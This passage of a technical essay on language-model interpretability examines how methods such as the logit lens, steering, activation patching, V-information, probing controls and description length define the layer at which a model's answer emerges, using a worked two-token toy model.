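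That figure is puzzling, because at the last layer the logit lens gives the model's own next-token distribution. If the vector makes the model name the capital in most cases, the capital should rank high there. The gap may come from a difference in scoring. Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens is scored only on whether it finds the answer's first token as the very next token. A model that writes another word or a line break before "Paris" would pass the steering test but could fail the lens test. The size of the gap for capitals is therefore not reliable evidence of how hard the answer is for a lens to detect.

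The readings after steering also vary by model. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the object-colour vector raised the logit lens's success rate from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama and Gemma, the vectors barely changed the readings on tasks that could be steered but not decoded.

Function vectors rarely decode to answers either. Even for vectors with over 90% steering accuracy, the top 50 tokens were mostly meaningless fragments. This is easier to interpret, because the model receives the same vector whether the question is about France or Italy, so the vector cannot contain the answer. It probably works more like a request for a capital, which later layers apply to the country in the prompt, much as in Variengien and Winsor's experiment.

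Successful steering at layer 4 therefore shows that a change there leaves the model enough computation to reach the answer, not that the answer first appears at that layer. When activation patching moved states between runs steered with vectors from differently worded prompts, recovery for capitals peaked at layers 12 to 18. So for the same task and model, steering points to layer 4, patching points to layers 12 to 18, and the logit lens identifies no layer.

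### When later layers stop mattering

An answer can also count as settled once further computation no longer affects it. The most direct test is to skip a layer and see what changes, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems, and skipped one layer s at a time by passing its input on unchanged:

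h(s, t) = h(s−1, t)

They then compared the update u(ℓ, t) that each later layer computed in the normal run with the update ū(ℓ, t) in the altered one:

relative change = ‖u(ℓ, t) − ū(ℓ, t)‖ / ‖u(ℓ, t)‖

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on later tokens. Apart from a few layers at the very top, the second half then had almost no effect on later computation and affected later predictions much less than the first half did.

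For the current token, however, layers in the second half mattered as much to the output probabilities as earlier layers. So by the middle of the model, the state at a given position seems to hold most of what later tokens will need from it, but the prediction at that position is still changing.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the probabilities of the next token. Logit lens readings fit this view, since they begin to approach the final distribution at about the same depth. It is less clear whether the answer is settled by then, because the researchers measured how far the output probabilities moved. A large shift can leave the top token unchanged, and a small one can change it when two tokens have similar probabilities. Finding the layer at which the answer is settled would require counting how often skipping each layer changes the top token.

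They also tested how long the model uses information from each token of the prompt. They replaced the state at one position and layer with an average state, so later layers could no longer get specific information from it. In an arithmetic example with Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle of the model and had little effect afterwards. The pattern was less clear for a two-step factual question, but the second half of the model again showed no sign of using the earlier tokens for the prediction.

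If this holds more generally, the last position contains the prompt information required for the answer by the middle of the network. When an answer first appears under the logit lens at three quarters of the depth, the delay need not be due to missing information from the prompt. It may still be due to computation within the last position, which replacing other tokens' states cannot reveal.

### Position, prompts and thresholds

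Interventions don't require researchers to choose a decoder, but they do require other choices, and the first is which token positions to patch. If researchers replace the states at every position with those from a source run, the remaining layers repeat the source run, so the model gives the source's answer whichever layer is patched, including layer 0. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls such patching uninformative for this reason, and patches only the last token before the model's choice.

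When a single position is patched, the layers at which the patch changes the answer depend on the position. *MicroLens* (2026) replaced the state at "Russia" in a question about its capital with a state from the same question about Japan. The model answered "Tokyo" for replacements up to layer 21 and "Moscow" from layer 22 onwards. Patching the subject's position changes the answer only until later tokens have received the information they need from it, whereas patching the last position changes the answer only once that information has arrived there. *MicroLens* describes the later tokens as already carrying the answer after this transfer, but the experiment would give the same result if they had received only the name of the country.

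The two prompts must also be chosen carefully. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), which transplants states between addition problems, uses only pairs with different sums that the model solves correctly without intervention. Otherwise, a failed transplant might only reflect the model's poor arithmetic, and a transfer between prompts with the same sum would be undetectable. When prompts differ in length, it is also unclear which positions correspond. *Temporal Preference Concepts* matches sections of the two prompts by their headings and interpolates between them, so matches within a section are only approximate.

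The result also depends on what counts as a transfer. *Post-Routing Arithmetic* requires the model to output exactly the source's sum. A graded measure uses the difference d between the logits of the source's and the target's answers:

shift = (d(patched) − d(target)) / (d(source) − d(target))

In the two-token model, with Paris as the source's answer, d is 2 on the France prompt and −2 on the Italy prompt. A transplant that raises d from −2 to −0.5 has a shift of 0.375, more than a third of the way to the source's value, but Rome still ranks first. An exact-answer criterion would count this transplant as a failure, while a criterion that requires a shift of at least 0.25 would count it as a success.

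Even when the transition is sharp, the transfer layer can come well after the layers where attention brought in most of the relevant information. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studies how Llama-3.1-8B Instruct follows an instruction to answer either from the given text or from its own prior knowledge. Patching the whole state suggested that the instruction took effect after layer 16, but could not show that attention had gradually brought it in over layers 13 to 16. For the answer from prior knowledge, whole-state patching pointed to layers 18 to 24. Experiments on individual components showed that attention brought this answer in mainly between layers 13 and 18, and that layer 24 suppressed a competing signal.

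### Unfamiliar states and repair

The model produced the transplanted state itself, but the state's new context may be unlike those in which it normally occurs. For example, no ordinary prompt would produce a last-position state about France after earlier tokens about Italy. Later layers may respond to this conflict in ways that reveal little about their normal behaviour. Gupta and colleagues combine even less compatible material by transplanting a state from a sentiment task into text from an exam.

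Steering can take the state further from normal because the researcher chooses the strength. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tries strengths (α) from 0.5 to 5 and reports the best accuracy across all strengths and layers. It also cites earlier work in which steering succeeded through "dormant pathways", connections that can change the output but that the model does not normally use. A successful intervention therefore shows that a direction can change the model's answer, but the direction may have a different effect in an ordinary run.

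Removing information brings the opposite risk, that the model makes up for the loss. Suppose we replace the France state at layer 1 of the two-token model with (0, 0). With the swapping layer, the final state is also (0, 0), and the probability of Paris falls from 0.88 to 0.50. With the re-reading layer, the final state is (2, −2), and the probability rises to 0.98. Layer 2 has retrieved the answer again from the prompt, but the result might wrongly suggest that the answer was already settled elsewhere before layer 1.

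Large models tolerate a good deal of damage, as Pythia-6.9B did when it lost single layers. Csordás and colleagues cite studies in which swapping neighbouring layers also did little harm, except at the beginning and end of the network. In another study they cite, removing half of the layers had no significant effect on MMLU scores but harmed performance on mathematical tasks. If an answer survives the removal of layer 20, it may have been complete before that layer, or later layers may have supplied what was missing.

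Two complementary tests can help detect this. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests whether a token's state is necessary by setting only that state to zero, and whether it is sufficient by setting all the others to zero. A state that is sufficient but not necessary suggests that the model has the information in more than one place, or can recover it. However, zeroing nearly every state in a layer is an extreme departure from normal operation, so a state may fail the sufficiency test only because the model has stopped working.

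Researchers can also prevent later layers from compensating for a removed contribution. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the input to each later layer separately and recorded how the later layer's update changed, without passing the change on. This measures which layers build directly on the missing contribution. Because the method does not produce a new answer, it can show that a later layer uses layer 20's contribution, but not whether the model would have reached "Paris" without it.

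## What a decoder-independent definition of emergence would require

An emergence layer would not depend on the decoder if it were defined as the first layer whose states contain the answer, however hard the answer is to extract. But every answer would then emerge at layer 0.

### An unlimited decoder finds everything at layer 0

Let H(ℓ) stand for the hidden states at all positions of the prompt at layer ℓ, and F(ℓ) for all the layers after ℓ together with the output step. The model's final prediction is

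p = F(ℓ) applied to H(ℓ), for every ℓ from 0 to L

because this is how the model computes it. A researcher who may use any decoder may use F(ℓ), which returns the model's exact output from any layer. At layer 0, F(ℓ) is the whole model. The starting vectors for "The capital of France is" therefore contain "Paris" in this sense, and so does the text of the prompt.

Decoder dependence is worse when emergence is defined by the correct answer rather than the model's own. An unlimited decoder could look up a country's capital in an encyclopedia, so it would find the correct answer at layer 0 even when the model gets it wrong.

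Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reach a similar conclusion through information theory. They discuss probes that look for grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, in the states of BERT. Let S be a sentence and T the property, and assume that no two sentences produce the same states. The map from sentences to states then has an inverse, and applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

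I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so the states hold exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. The argument does not depend on BERT or on the choice of layer. If we plotted the mutual information between the answer and all the states at each layer, we would get a horizontal line. In the two-token model, where the answer is Paris on 80% of prompts and Rome on 20%, the line is at

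−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and the states encoding it, and that researchers should therefore always use the most accurate probe they can find. That is good advice for estimating mutual information, but mutual information cannot show the layer at which an answer first appears if it is the same at every layer. They recommend that future work study "ease of extraction" instead, but do not define the term.

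### What changes with a single position

The argument fails at layer 0 for most decoders, because they use only the last-position state, which is the same for France and Italy prompts. In the two-token model, the mutual information between the last-position state and the answer is 0 bits at layer 0 and 0.72 bits from layer 1 on.

In a real model, this restriction may delay the trivial result by only one layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different last-position states in standard transformers. The proof treats the model as a smooth function of its weights. For any two prompts, the last-position states coincide either for all possible weights or only for a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. One example of weights that give the two prompts different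 states rules out the first case, and the paper shows that training does not move a model into the zero-probability set.

The theorem concerns the final layer, but Nikolaou and colleagues also searched earlier layers for different prompts that produce the same state. They compared about five billion pairs of prompts, counting two states as the same if they were within one millionth of each other, and found no matches at any layer of any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart at layer 1 and 0.620 apart at the last layer. The layer-1 state at "is" therefore probably identifies the whole prompt. An unlimited decoder could reconstruct the prompt from that state, run the model on the prompt and return "Paris".

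The reconstruction could take an enormous amount of computation. Nikolaou and colleagues have an efficient algorithm, but it needs the states at all positions. It goes from left to right, trying vocabulary tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, taking 28 seconds on average. For "The capital of France is", which has five tokens, it would need at most 5 × 50,257 trials, or about 250,000. With only the last state, a search through all five-token prompts could take 50,257⁵ trials, or about 3 × 10²³. Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method for this case to future work. For the easier case with all positions, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise distinguishes the existence of a single correct input from the difficulty of computing it efficiently.

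If the prompt can be recovered from both layer 1 and layer 20, the layers can differ only in how hard the answer is to extract. A definition of emergence must therefore limit which states the decoder has access to, what kind of function it computes, or how much computation it uses.

### Whether the model supplies a limit

A limit on what a decoder reads would be natural if it came from the model's computation. Researchers choose to restrict the decoder to the last position, which is a sensible way to study when information arrives there. The final prediction depends only on the last position's final state, but information at other positions can still reach it after layer 10, because later layers can attend to the layer-10 state at "France".

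*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) offers a natural way to choose the kind of function. It proposes that a probe should measure how much information a component of the model could use, and so should have the same architecture as that component. At the final layer, the component is a linear map followed by softmax, so the probe should be linear. The paper also discusses other principles, which favor using only linear probes, probes complex enough to extract all the information, or the simplest probes that perform well.

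In the middle of the network, both the next attention step and the whole stack of remaining layers read the layer-10 state, so applying the principle requires choosing which component counts. A decoder modelled on one layer would have the same capacity at every depth, which would make layers comparable. A decoder modelled on the whole stack, with access to all positions, would bring back the trivial result. The principle also concerns what a component could use with suitable weights, but the model's actual next layer has fixed weights and may not use information that a retrained copy would.

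### One decoder or the best of a class

The simplest solution is for everyone to use the same decoder, such as the logit lens. Results would then be reproducible, but they would still partly measure how well each model's output matrix suits its intermediate states. This is why, with the logit lens, "which" first appears at layer 8 of GPT-2-large but only at the last layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

Researchers could instead state a class V of decoders and report the earliest layer at which any of them succeeds:

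ℓ*(V) = the smallest ℓ for which some f in V gives the right answer on at least a share c of prompts

The same decoder has to be used for all the prompts at a layer. If each prompt could have its own, a decoder that always returns "Paris" would put the answer to every France prompt at layer 0. Even a single shared decoder that always returns "Paris" is enough in the two-token model if c is 80%, so the answers should be balanced.

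Adding decoders to the class can lower ℓ* but never raise it, because the original decoders are still available. In practice, a larger class may do worse if there is too little data to find its best member. With balanced answers, ℓ* in the two-token model is 2 for the logit lens alone and 1 for affine decoders. The definition is clear once V is fixed, but it provides no reason to prefer one V over another.

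### V-information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure, in bits, how much information a class of decoders can extract from a state. They motivate the idea with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans but are useless to someone who can't break the code.

Each decoder f in the class V returns a distribution over answers, either from a state or from no input at all, written ∅. If X is the state and Y the answer, the definitions are

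H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V can achieve

H_V(Y | ∅) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y) that any f in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | ∅) is the loss of the constant-prediction baseline. V-information subtracts the loss of the best decoder in V from this baseline, so a decoder gets no credit for knowing which answers are common. V must also include decoders that ignore the state, so that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

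In the two-token model, with the correct capital as the answer, the best constant gives Paris 0.8 and has a loss of 0.72 bits. V-information at the last position is then as follows, in bits:

| Layer | Any function | Affine decoders | Logit lens or a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | up to 0.72 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.72 | up to 0.72 | 0.54 |

At layer 1, the swap matrix gives the right capital a probability of 0.88. Its loss is 0.18 bits, an improvement of 0.54 bits on the constant. Multiplying the matrix by larger and larger numbers moves the probability towards 1 and the improvement towards 0.72 bits, though no finite matrix reaches 0.72.

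The last column uses a class containing only the logit lens and constants. At layer 1 the logit lens gives the right capital a probability of 0.12, for a loss of 3.07 bits. The constant has a lower loss, so V-information is zero. At layer 2 the logit lens gives the right capital a probability of 0.88, and V-information rises to 0.54 bits.

This rise is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits mutual information, because mutual information stays at 0.72 bits between layers 1 and 2. Layer 2 only rewrites the state in a form that the logit lens can decode. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a feature computed from data creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. When they say V-information violates the inequality, they mean that the inequality does not hold for V-information, though it still holds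 for mutual information.

The rise from layer 0 to layer 1 has a different cause. The mutual information at the last position itself increases, because attention brings in information about the country from elsewhere in the prompt. The inequality would rule out this increase only if the layer-1 state depended solely on the layer-0 state at the same position. It does apply to the states at all positions taken together, which already held 0.72 bits at layer 0.

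V-information still depends on the class of decoders. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that states can hold much information about a label but little usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear. Suppose (0, 0) and (1, 1) stand for Paris, (0, 1) and (1, 0) stand for Rome, and all four states are equally common. The state determines the answer, so it carries 1 bit of information about it. Affine decoders get 0 bits because no straight line separates the two cities, but a small neural network would get the full bit.

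Converting bits into an emergence layer also requires a threshold, and a threshold treats common and rare answers differently. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, pointwise V-information, which in the notation above is

PVI = log₂ f[h](y) − log₂ f∅(y)

Here f is the best decoder with access to the state h, f∅ is the best constant prediction, and y is the right answer. The value is negative if f gives y a lower probability than f∅ does. In the two-token model, a decoder that gives the right capital a probability of 1 gains 0.32 bits on a France prompt and 2.32 bits on an Italy prompt. With a threshold of 1 bit, Rome emerges at layer 1 and Paris never emerges. If the two countries were equally common, each answer would gain exactly 1 bit.

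Researchers can also replace the constant with a stronger baseline B, such as the current token or the state at the previous layer. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the decoder both B and the state, and measures how much the state adds:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

The formula can give a different result from testing B and h separately and subtracting the scores. If the answer can be decoded from B on half of the prompts and from h on the other half, the separate scores may be equal even though h adds a lot to B. When B is the previous layer, the formula measures what has newly become usable at this layer. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "emerges", but the result still depends on V.

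### Control tasks and selectivity

Another way to choose a decoder is to test how much it can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from states that preserve their input, given enough training data. They therefore train each probe again on a control task, where every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

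Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model with two contextual layers:

| Probe | Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on the control task, so most of the extra capacity goes into memorizing. The linear probe is more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because the identity of the word is easier to read at layer 1.

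A control task for capitals could pair each country with a randomly chosen capital, such as France with Nairobi. If an affine decoder learns these false pairs from layer-10 states as easily as the true ones, its success with the true pairs is no evidence that the model has retrieved any capital by layer 10. Testing on countries left out of the decoder's training data would be stricter, because the decoder could match random pairs there only by chance. To succeed on the true pairs, it would have to learn a pattern that holds across countries, though it might still be computing the capitals itself instead of reading out ones the model had already retrieved.

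Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language, and that the ideal solution to a control task is a simple lookup table. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method based on prompts scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure, it was the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe.

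The choice of control also depends on which shortcut a researcher wants to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from written reasoning lead to the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the second control, so they must use information beyond position. The average margin in LLaMA 3.1 8B was 0.284 in AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

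### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, charge a decoder for its complexity instead of fixing it in advance. They imagine that Alice knows the states and the labels, while Bob knows only the states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have a decoder p, the message takes

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) bits, with the sum over all examples i

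This is the usual training loss. But Bob does not have Alice's trained decoder, so her message must also convey the decoder. Voita and Titov use two codes to do this.

The variational code sends the decoder's weights explicitly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a distribution over possible weights. Training produces a second distribution β, which is spread out where the exact weights matter little, and the total length is

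KL(β ‖ α) − average of Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) over weights drawn from β

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without a decoder. She and Bob then train the same decoder on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue:

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | its states), with the sum over the later blocks

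K is the number of possible labels. A decoder that learns quickly from a few examples gives a short code.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the variational code took 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the real ones. The random labels followed no pattern, so the probe needed a much larger set of weights to reproduce them. The codes were also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could change whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy, but the code was always shorter at layer 1.

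Description length and selectivity thus rank these layers differently, though both are meant to correct the faults of accuracy. Layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2 by description length (85 kilobits against 103), but worse by selectivity.

The main objection to description length is that Alice and Bob must first agree on a prior for the variational code, or on an architecture, a learning algorithm and a division into blocks for the online code. The result also depends on the amount of data. Suppose that sending the swap matrix for layer 1 of the two-token model takes 40 bits more than sending a constant. The matrix saves 0.54 bits per prompt, so it makes up for the extra 40 bits after about 74 prompts. The answer would emerge at layer 1 in a dataset of 100 prompts but not in one of 50.

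Penalizing a decoder's complexity does not settle whether it translates an answer or computes it, because the two kinds of decoder could have equally long codes. A matrix that maps 200 countries to their capitals needs 200 pairs of directions. A matrix that maps the middle-layer directions for 200 capitals to their output directions also needs 200 pairs, unless a simple rule covers them all.

### A causal definition

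The transfer layer, the layer from which a transplanted last-position state carries its answer into another run, can be found without a decoder or a trained map. But it still depends on the target prompt, and a transplant moves everything in the state at once. To test whether the state contains "Paris" and not just "France", a researcher has to replace only the part that represents the capital, and finding that part brings back the problem of unlimited decoding.

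*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of partial replacement. An alignment map is an invertible function that converts a state into new variables, some of which should correspond to a step in a proposed algorithm, such as "the capital is Paris". The researcher swaps those variables between two runs, converts the result back into a state, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm fits any network if the map can be any invertible function. One assumption is that different inputs produce different states. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved this for the last position.

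In their experiments, the type of alignment map changed how the layers compared. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of inputs either both matched or both differed. With linear maps, the intermediate step "the first pair matches" was much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With nonlinear maps, it was almost perfectly detectable in every layer. Nonlinear maps also achieved perfect scores on a task about who receives an object in a short story, even when applied to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all.

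Restricting the maps to linear ones does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tests with a more expressive map, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Sutter and colleagues caution that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They also found that simpler maps became sufficient as Pythia-410M trained, and that a linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. So researchers can learn something about a network from how complex a map must be to succeed, even when success with the most complex map is uninformative.

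### Whether a definition should survive a change of coordinates

Suppose someone rewrote the two-token model so that layer 1 produced (2, 0) for France and (0, 2) for Italy, and layer 2 added nothing. The model would make the same predictions, and its layer-1 states would distinguish the same prompts, but the logit lens would return Paris at layer 1 instead of layer 2. If the rewritten model is the old one in a different notation, a good definition should give both the same emergence layer, so it can't be based on the logit lens.

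It is debatable whether the original and rewritten models are the same model. Each layer of a transformer adds its update without converting the state first, so all layers share one coordinate system. If we rotate that system everywhere and adjust the weights to match, including the output matrix, the logit lens gives the same readings as before (provided that the normalization treats all directions alike). Changing the coordinates at layer 1 alone, however, changes the updates. On a France prompt, layer 2 added (2, −2) before the change and adds nothing after it. Someone who counts the updates as part of the computation can reasonably say that the rewritten model produces Paris one layer earlier.

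The best affine decoder gives the same result after any invertible affine change to the state at a single layer, because the decoder can undo the change, so V-information for affine decoders also stays the same. V-information can change if the size of the decoder's weights is limited, because stretching the state changes the weights the decoder needs. Description length can change too, because a prior may favour some weights over others.

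A definition would become trivial again if it had to give the same result after every invertible change to the states, including nonlinear ones. If all prompts have different states at layer 1, some invertible function moves the states of all prompts answered by "Paris" to one side of a plane and all other states to the other side. A linear decoder can then read the answer perfectly. If the definition counts that answer as present after the change, it must also count it as present before the change, and the same argument applies to every other answer at layer 1.

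The choice of permitted coordinate changes is thus closely tied to the choice of decoder class. Sutter and colleagues describe three hypotheses about how networks encode information: in individual numbers in the state, in linear subspaces, or in arbitrary nonlinear ones. Each hypothesis supports a different choice, and they note that earlier work on probes never resolved how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy.

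The transfer layer found by transplanting a whole state does not change under any invertible change of coordinates. If both runs use the new coordinates, the transplanted state is the same state in new notation, so the remaining layers produce the same output. With the re-reading version of layer 2, which looks up the country again in the prompt, the transfer layer is 2 in any coordinates. The result is not trivial, because the remaining layers have fixed weights that nobody has adjusted to find the answer. This is a strong reason to include a transplant whenever a paper reports an emergence layer.

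### A curve instead of a single layer

None of these definitions removes the researcher's choices, but a paper can show how much the result depends on them. It can plot the emergence layer against the capacity of the decoder instead of reporting one layer. For linear decoders, a convenient scale runs from the logit lens to the tuned lens. If we write the translator's matrix as

A = I + C

where I is the identity, then the rank of the correction C is the number of independent directions that it can read from. Rank 0 with no bias term gives the logit lens, and full rank gives an ordinary tuned lens. Small neural networks could extend the scale beyond affine maps. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that low ranks are informative, because limiting their linear probe to rank 10 lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.2 points and on the control task by 7.2.

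A report on when an answer emerges would then include:

1. The answer, the token position and the criterion, with prompts that balance the possible answers.
2. The emergence layer at several decoder capacities, measured on prompts that the decoders did not see in training.
3. The same measurements for the best constant, for the current token alone and for shuffled states, plus a control task if the decoder might be able to look up the answer.
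4. Both the first and the last crossing, to show whether the answer persists.
5. The transfer layer from a transplant between prompts with different answers.

Training more decoders takes most of the compute, but training them at five or six capacities should be feasible for models of the size that Belrose and colleagues tested.

For the two-token model with equal numbers of France and Italy prompts, the curve looks like this:

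| Decoder | Emergence layer |
|---|---|
| Best constant | None |
| Logit lens (rank 0) | 2 |
| Rank-1 correction | 1 |
| Any function of the last-position state | 1 |
| Any function of the states at all positions | 0 |

The first and last crossings are the same for each decoder. A rank-1 correction is enough because the swap matrix differs from the identity by a matrix of rank 1. The transfer layer is 1 or 2, depending on how layer 2 works.

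In a real model, a nearly flat curve would mean that the emergence layer hardly depends on the decoder over the range tested. If "Paris" appeared at layer 24 with rank 0 and at layer 22 with full rank, two papers using different lenses would report roughly the same layer. If it appeared at layer 24 with rank 0 and at layer 6 with full rank, the paper would need to explain what the correction does, starting with the control task. The transfer layer is a separate check. If it were 20, the layer-6 state would not yet determine the model's answer in another prompt, even if a decoder could read "Paris" from it. If it were 6, that state would already determine the answer, though the model might still have to turn "France" into "Paris".
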